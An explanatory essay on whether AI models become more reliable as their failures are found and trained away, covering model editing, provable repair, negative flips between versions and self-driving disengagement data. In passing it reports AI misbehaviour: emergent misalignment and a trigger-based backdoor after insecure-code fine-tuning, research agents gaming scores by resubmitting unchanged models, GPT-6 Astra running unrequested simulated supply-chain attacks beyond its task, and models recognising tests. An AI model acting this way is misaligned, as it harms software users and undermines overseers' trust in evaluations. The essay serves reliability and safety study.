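Editing a fact in a model's weights should also change the facts that follow from it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested this with 5,000 edits and found that editing methods often failed to change the implied facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, worked better.

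Later work found that even edits to facts were less reliable than they had seemed. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used edits to correct mistakes that language models had made on question-answering tests. The edits succeeded only 38.5% of the time, whereas earlier studies had reported about 96%. One reason was that earlier testers had supplied the correct beginning of each answer and asked the model only for the next token. In normal use, a model continues from its own words, so one wrong word can make the rest of the answer wrong. Yang and colleagues also edited the same model repeatedly, as a company correcting reported mistakes would, and found that the methods failed drastically after only 1,000 edits.

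Some edits with ROME did much worse damage and ruined the model at once. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) traced this to a fault in the editing program, which is ordinary code. The formula for the new table uses the key several times, and the division makes the edit the right size only if the key is the same each time. The original program used the averaged key in some places and the key from a single sentence in others, which made the change far too large for some facts. After Gupta et al. corrected the inconsistency, the sudden collapses no longer appeared in their tests.

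### Repairs with a guarantee

For small networks, engineers can prove that a repair works. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) look for the smallest change to one layer that makes a network correct on a list of chosen inputs. The main difficulty is that changing a weight can switch later units on or off, which makes the effect on the output hard to calculate. They avoid this by using the original weights to determine which units are on and the repaired weights to calculate the values.

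When the pattern of active units is fixed, the output depends linearly on one layer's weights. A requirement such as "the score for *stop* must be higher than the score for *speed limit*" then becomes a linear inequality in those weights. A standard algorithm can find the smallest change that satisfies every inequality, or prove that no change to that layer can.

The guarantee covers only the chosen inputs, so a slightly different photograph of the same stop sign may still fail. Sotoudeh and Thakur can also guarantee a whole line or plane of inputs by dividing it into pieces and checking the corners of each. But the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of input values. A box of inputs has 32 corners for an aircraft collision-avoidance network that researchers often use, which has five inputs, and about 10^236 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels.

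In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) removed the need for two sets of weights and repaired larger image networks on individual inputs. A further obstacle with language models is that no one can write an inequality for an honest answer to a customer's question, as they can for recognising a stop sign.

### One cause, many kinds of failure

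Predicting reliability from a count of faults assumes that repairing one fault leaves the others unchanged. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported a counterexample in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security hole. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some recommended that AI enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice or praised dictators. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

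The broad misbehaviour depended on the users' requests in the training examples as well as on the insecure code. When the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same code did not produce the misbehaviour. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. Its misbehaviour in other areas appeared only with the trigger, so testers who didn't know about the trigger could easily have missed the problem.

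In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an internal cause of the misbehaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after harmful training, and tested the ones whose activity had increased most. A small number of features controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made the original model give misaligned answers, and decreasing it made misaligned models behave better. Training a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code was also enough to bring its rate of misaligned answers close to zero.

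A tester who sorted this model's failures by subject might have counted insecure code, dangerous advice, hostility to humans and praise for dictators as four faults. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound would then guarantee only a quarter of the time between failures that it would for one fault. Counting them as one fault fits the evidence better, because the failures appeared together and mostly disappeared together. Because they are connected, one repair can remove several kinds of failure, but one bad training decision can also create them.

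The experiment is an extreme case, since few companies would knowingly train a model on 6,000 answers that all contain security holes. Mistakes in ordinary training may have less unified effects. The tests after retraining also couldn't show whether the cause was gone or only inactive on the questions asked. Still, the clustering experiments by Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that failures in image networks often have partly shared causes too.

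### Repair without an address

Further training, the usual remedy, doesn't require developers to know where in the weights the problem is. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied whether AI agents could design such training. They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), invented claims and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. The agents searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a small language model for about 30 minutes, and used the result to plan the next attempt.

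Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that achieved 80%, 80% and 10% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If it made no improvement on any one benchmark, its overall score would be zero.

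The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, which published the work, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, so a "mitigated" failure could still be about three-quarters unsolved. Some of these scores are slightly inflated because each is the best of many noisy measurements.

Chen and colleagues therefore tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method did better than the original. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every failure. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the gains did not carry over to others. The agents could fix a failure more generally only when the tests represented it in several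 ways.

Almost none of this depended on finding the bug in the weights. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one answer to another. The main exception was jailbreaks, where many methods also edited an internal direction that other researchers had already found to be associated with refusing requests.

The checks for side effects were much narrower than the checks for success. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. Suppose a test had 500 questions and the original model got 60% right. Each interval would extend about four percentage points either way, so a method could pass even if it lowered the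 score by eight points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure.

The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods, most of which resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None became a reported result. Honest mistakes are a more serious worry. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor agents notice, particularly on tasks where success is hard to judge. Public benchmarks reduce this risk for the ten chosen failures, but the agents can't work on a failure that nobody knows how to measure.

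Chen and colleagues also warn that repairing one failure can make another worse. Their main experiments did not test this because they dealt with one failure at a time. In a separate trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten, made the model better at recognising tests, or made it refuse more harmless requests. The agent made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best method used around 2,400 training examples and scored 65% in simulated conversations. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

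## Does a model become more reliable as its failures are found and trained away?

After a programmer adds the missing century rule to the leap-year function, anyone can read the new line and see that it covers every century year. If a network makes the same mistake, its developers would add 2100 to the training data with the correct label and retrain it. The network might memorise that one answer and still fail on 2200. It might learn that no century year except 2000 is a leap year, which fixes 2200 but breaks 2400. Or it might learn the whole rule. A tester who tries only 2100 will see a correct answer in all three cases. Whether correcting a model's failures lowers its failure rate depends on how often retraining has each effect.

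### Testing a repair

When a test exposes a failure in an ordinary program, the same test can show whether the repair worked, because programmers rarely write the answer to one test into the code. Retraining a network on its failures, however, teaches it the answers to those examples. In *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) therefore consider retesting a network on its retraining examples uninformative and probably misleading. Developers need separate examples to find out whether anything else improved.

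Some failures are much more useful for retraining than others. Wang and colleagues built a tool, CLOVER, that searches for slightly altered images that a network misclassifies. It favours images whose close neighbours the network misclassifies in the same way. In their example, a network misclassifies two images with equal confidence, but its average confidence in the wrong answer is 0.57 across the first image's neighbours and 0.82 across the second's. CLOVER would choose the second image for retraining because it probably represents a larger region of failures. Retraining on CLOVER's images improved accuracy on a separate set of attacked images by 48% to 100% more than retraining on images from an earlier tool. The number of failures that developers have trained away is therefore a poor guide to how much more reliable the model has become.

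Retraining can fix failures outside the training data, as it did for most of the held-out images in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiment. But when Chen and colleagues' AI agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their repairs did not carry over to other benchmarks.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is an input that the old version of a model handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Measured as shares of all inputs, they account for the whole change between versions:

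new failure rate = old failure rate − positive flips + negative flips

A company that publishes only the two failure rates can therefore hide many new failures. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of the image network ResNet-152 that differed only in the random numbers that started their training. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test photographs. Replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the photographs and correct errors on about as many. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network, with ResNet-152 introduced errors on 3%.

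Since a negative flip is one of the new model's errors, a model with few errors can't have many flips. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides the flips by the new model's error rate. For the two copies of ResNet-152, this gives 5.2/21.7, so the old network was right on about a quarter of the photographs that the new one got wrong. If the two networks' errors were independent, the share would be 78.3%. Most errors therefore seem to come from photographs that are hard for both networks, but a large minority depend on chance differences in training.

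Software engineers look for this kind of damage by rerunning old tests after every change. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the same idea to language models of the time and found negative flips across a standard set of language tasks. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) studies a case closer to ordinary repair, in which developers collect more examples and retrain on the old and new data. The new model is more accurate but has a high rate of negative flips. Rerunning old tests can also miss some damage, because a new model may still classify an image correctly but have become easier to fool with a slightly altered copy, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out.

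Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the loss for each training example:

penalty = (*α* + *β* · *c*) · distance between the two models' outputs

Here *c* is 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 if it didn't, while *α* and *β* set the strength of the penalty. A large *β* discourages the new model from changing correct answers but leaves it freer to change wrong ones. Yan and colleagues tested this by training a smaller network twice on the same photographs:

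| How they trained the new network | New error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Extra weight on examples the old network got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Many networks averaged together, for both old and new | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the flips while reducing accuracy only slightly. Averaging many networks worked even better, but required about 16 times as many weights.

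### What updates to language models break

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for negative flips in real releases of open-weight language models. In one of their test questions, a teacher gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students paying $15. Qwen2.5 correctly answered that she earns $7,425 a week. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which is the income from 13 classes instead of 33.

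They compared five pairs of old and new models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the comparisons included between 43 and 125 problems that the old model had solved, and each update broke 10 to 17 of them. On MBPP, which has 500 problems, the old models had solved 121 to 296, and each update broke 17 to 40. So every update broke at least 8% of the old model's correct solutions on HumanEval and at least 5.7% on MBPP. (These rates are higher than they would be on Yan and colleagues' measure, which divides by all the test inputs.)

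Some of these flips may come from near-ties between possible next tokens and not from lasting damage. Sheng and Lu took one answer per problem from each model, always choosing the most probable next token, so a tiny change in the weights could change the answer. With random sampling, if both versions solve a problem 80% of the time, comparing one answer from each will still show a negative flip 16% of the time, although the model is no worse. The tested models are also small, and large commercial models may have different flip rates.

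Predicting what an update will break is difficult. Sheng and Lu found that the flips were not limited to questions on which the old model was least confident, and that the best predictor of a flip depended on the task and the pair of models. They suggest sending risky requests back to the old model, but they have shown only in principle that this can work, and a company would have to keep both models running.

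*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a more cautious change for models that answer questions about images. It adds a veto that can replace an answer with an abstention but can't otherwise change the model's answers. The veto may suppress some correct answers, but it can't create new wrong ones.

Frequent negative flips can also cancel the benefit of long use. If a model had 50 countable faults and each month's retraining replaced ten of them with new ones, those ten would have had only 730 hours of use by the end of the month. By Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, they could cause up to 10/(2.718 × 730), or about 0.005 failures per hour. The guaranteed mean time to failure could therefore never exceed 198 hours, even after ten years. Without the new faults, it would reach about 4,762 hours after ten years.

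### Ten faults or a million rare contexts

Even if retraining never broke anything, its benefit would depend on how many separate causes produced the failures. For example, two models might each fail on 1% of requests. Model A has ten faults, each causing a failure on one request in 1,000. Model B fails in a million rare contexts, such as an unusual combination of subject, wording and circumstances, and each context causes one failure in 100 million requests. Fixing five faults would halve A's failure rate, while fixing the failures in a thousand contexts would lower B's only from 1% to 0.999%.

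More generally, suppose a model starts with a failure rate of *p*, divided equally among *N* causes. If developers check every answer and fix each cause the first time it produces a failure, the expected failure rate after *n* requests is

*p* · exp(−*pn*/*N*)

| Answers checked | Model A (ten faults) | Model B (a million contexts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 700 | 0.5% | 0.99999% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005% | 0.9999% |
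| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.999% |
| 70 million | practically zero | 0.5% |

Developers could make A nearly perfect in a few weeks. One person checking an answer a minute would need about 650 years of full-time work to halve B's failure rate.

As *N* grows and *p* stays the same, the exponent approaches zero and the failure rate stays at *p*. This is Bishop and Bloomfield's limiting case of a program with infinitely many tiny faults. Their bound doesn't help with Model B either, because after 100,000 requests it is 3.7 failures per request, and a request can fail at most once.

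Developers could tell which kind of model they have by collecting 100 failures before fixing any. Each fault in Model A would appear about ten times, while Model B's 100 failures would almost certainly come from 100 different contexts. But developers would have to decide when two failures have the same cause, the difficulty that led to counts of both five and forty for the same misread traffic signs.

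Generalisation can make Model B improve much faster. If retraining on one failure also fixes 999 similar contexts, B improves as though it had only 1,000 faults, and its failure rate halves after about 70,000 requests. This only requires that training on one failure fixes the others, not that they share a fault in the software engineer's sense. But if each round of retraining also breaks 1,000 equally common contexts that used to work, B's failure rate stays the same.

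A real model may have both kinds of failure. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warn that an AI system's reliability may not approach 100% as testing continues, although software reliability models usually assume that it does. AI systems depend more on their surroundings than ordinary software does, and they may contain errors that nobody can remove. The paper mentions a 1990 reliability model by Bastani and Chen that adds a failure rate that falls with time to one that stays fixed.

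Suppose eight faults like Model A's cause failures on 0.8% of requests, and rare contexts like Model B's cause failures on another 0.2%. The failure rate from the eight faults halves with every 700 requests checked, so the total falls from 1% to 0.6%, then to 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.25%. No realistic amount of checking would bring the total much below 0.2%, though someone who saw only the first two drops might expect further repairs to bring it close to zero.

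### A growth model for a network under attack

Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, tried to fit growth models to a network's failures directly. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, describe the experiment:

1. Train an image network on 50,000 small photographs of everyday objects until it reaches a set accuracy, such as 70%.
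2. Use two standard attacks to alter the other 10,000 photographs, with varying amounts of noise.
3. Test the network on a mixture of altered and unaltered photographs, and count the ones it misclassifies.
4. Retrain it on the mixture, then attack it again, for about 30 rounds.

The network's accuracy fell when the attacks began, then recovered and improved. Faddi and colleagues fitted several growth curves to the running total of misclassifications. In a simplified form, these curves are

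expected failures by round *t* = *ω* · (1 − *q*₁ · *q*₂ · … · *q*ₜ)

where *ω* is the number of failures that endless testing would reveal, and each *q* is the chance that a failure stays hidden during that round. The values of *q* can depend on conditions such as the amount of noise. Faddi and colleagues used 90% of the data to fit the curves and the remaining 10% to check their predictions. With 30 rounds, that leaves only three to predict.

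The rise in accuracy is evidence that retraining helped against these attacks. But a good fit would not show that the network was running out of failures, because every curve of this kind is built to level off at a finite total. Suppose the network misclassified 1,000 images in every round. The total would grow forever, but fitting the curve to 30 rounds would still give a finite *ω*, perhaps a very large one.

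The experiment also counts failures, whereas growth models for software usually count each fault once and assume that repairing it prevents it from causing further failures. If the attacks kept using the same 10,000 photographs, some of the improvement may come from the memorisation that Wang and colleagues warn about.

### Self-driving cars in California

The best-known field data come from California, where companies that test self-driving cars with a person at the wheel must report disengagements. A disengagement happens when a car leaves autonomous mode because the driver sees a need to take over or the software detects one. Companies also report their mileage, so analysts can calculate disengagements per mile.

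Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied 479 disengagements that four companies reported between December 2017 and November 2019. Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2026 with a simpler model, in which a company's expected number of disengagements in month *t* is

miles driven × exp(*α* + *βt*)

The number *β* determines how the rate per mile changes each month. If it is negative, the cars are disengaging less often.

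| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.08 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.12 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,871 | 0.23 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 97,780 | 0.59 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

At these rates, Cruise's disengagements per mile halved about every ten months and Pony AI's about every five. Zoox shows no improvement, though its cars drove too few miles for the data to rule out a modest trend. Waymo's rate may have fallen slightly, but the interval includes no change. Pan and colleagues widened that interval because Waymo's disengagements were more clustered than chance would produce.

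Hong and colleagues reported a clear decline in Waymo's disengagement rate, from about 0.1 per thousand miles to about 0.05. With their rounded parameters, the rate starts at about 0.076, rises to 0.094 after eight months and then falls to 0.056. A model that allows only one steady trend averages the rise and the fall, which seems to be part of why its result differs from theirs.

The same curve also assumes that disengagements will run out. For a Waymo car driving 1,000 miles every day, it predicts about 60 disengagements in the first two years and about 26 in all the years after that. Two years of data can't justify that prediction. Hong and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve, which fitted Waymo's record better.

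Pony AI's hundredfold improvement, from about ten disengagements per thousand miles to about 0.1, is less impressive than its slope suggests. All of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little, so the drop from that starting rate is weak evidence about the rest of the fleet.

Disengagements are an imperfect measure of failure. A cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over. The data also don't show where the companies drove. Suppose a company's cars disengage once per 1,000 miles downtown and once per 20,000 miles in the suburbs. If the company cuts the downtown share of its driving from 20% to 5%, its overall rate falls by about 60% with no change to the software.

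A self-driving car contains a lot of ordinary code as well as learned networks, and engineers were improving both. The falling rates at Cruise and Pony AI could reflect successful retraining, but also better maps, better hand-written rules or easier roads.

### Comparing successive models

Successive language models have improved on some fixed measures. The time horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 imply, on the type of curve that METR fits, that the failure rate on one-hour software tasks fell from about 50% to 28% between the two models, while the rate on 15-minute tasks fell only from 20% to about 15%. A few failures on very easy tasks could account for much of this difference in improvement between long and short tasks.

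There are also signs of progress on safety. Biased reasoning has decreased across Anthropic's models, and the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed longer to break a newer system's safeguards.

But in other tests, a newer model failed more often than an older one. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a September 2026 article on the news site The Next Web, describes the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on software that other people would go on to install, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated, and OpenAI's cyberattack classifiers were off when the institute tested Astra, so these are not failure rates for the public service.

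Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since a model has to both attempt such an attack and succeed at it. If both models made an attempt in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, the results would be almost exactly the published ones. With these hypothetical figures, Astra would be no more inclined to attack than Sol, but it would still do more than four times as much harm. A tendency can therefore go unnoticed in an older model that lacks the skill to act on it, and become dangerous in its successor.

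OpenAI later shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI therefore could not count on a later version being safe enough to release, though the report gives no failure rates to show whether GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6.

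A measured failure rate can also fall without the model becoming more reliable. Li and colleagues found that newer models were generally better at recognising tests. Suppose an old model recognises half of its tests and a new one recognises three-quarters, and neither fails on a test it recognises. If both fail on 1% of real requests and 1% of the tests they don't recognise, the measured failure rate will be 0.5% for the old model and 0.25% for the new one.

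### A repaired version or a new product?

These comparisons measure reliability growth only if a new model is in some sense a repaired version of the old one. Each release of the Shuttle's software clearly was, because almost nine-tenths of it had already been tested and flown. Retraining a model can slightly change nearly every weight, and starting over from random weights keeps none of the old ones, so developers can't identify a part of the new model to which the old model's record still applies.

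Developers can still apply what they learned from an old model to a new one. Failures that users reported in the old model can become training examples and tests for the new one, even if the two have entirely different weights. Aircraft manufacturers similarly use lessons from one aircraft to improve the next. This is a reason to expect later models to do better on known failures, but we can infer little from it about failures that only the new model has, or those it can cause only because it is more capable.

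Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change to an AI system, including changes the system makes to itself, as a repair with its own version number. They advise engineers to test each version independently, compare its failures per hour or per tool call with the previous version's, and be ready to find that the change made the system worse. Companies could make these comparisons privately with their own records, but Pan and colleagues know of no public dataset that records both AI agents' failures and how much the agents were used. Outside researchers therefore can't yet do for agents what they did for self-driving cars.

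By measuring negative flips, a company can reuse some of the evidence about an old version. The new failure rate can't be higher than the old rate plus the rate of negative flips. Suppose a company has shown that its old model fails less than once in a million requests. It could run both versions on three million new requests and look for answers that the update broke. If it found none, the 95% upper bound on the rate of negative flips would be one in a million, and the new model's failure rate would be at most about two in a million.

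The company would have to run as many tests as before, but people would need to check only the requests that the two versions answered differently. For a network that sorts photographs, that might be a few per cent of the requests. Two versions of a chatbot word almost every reply differently, so people would have to check nearly all three million, or the company would need an automatic judge that almost never misses a change in meaning.
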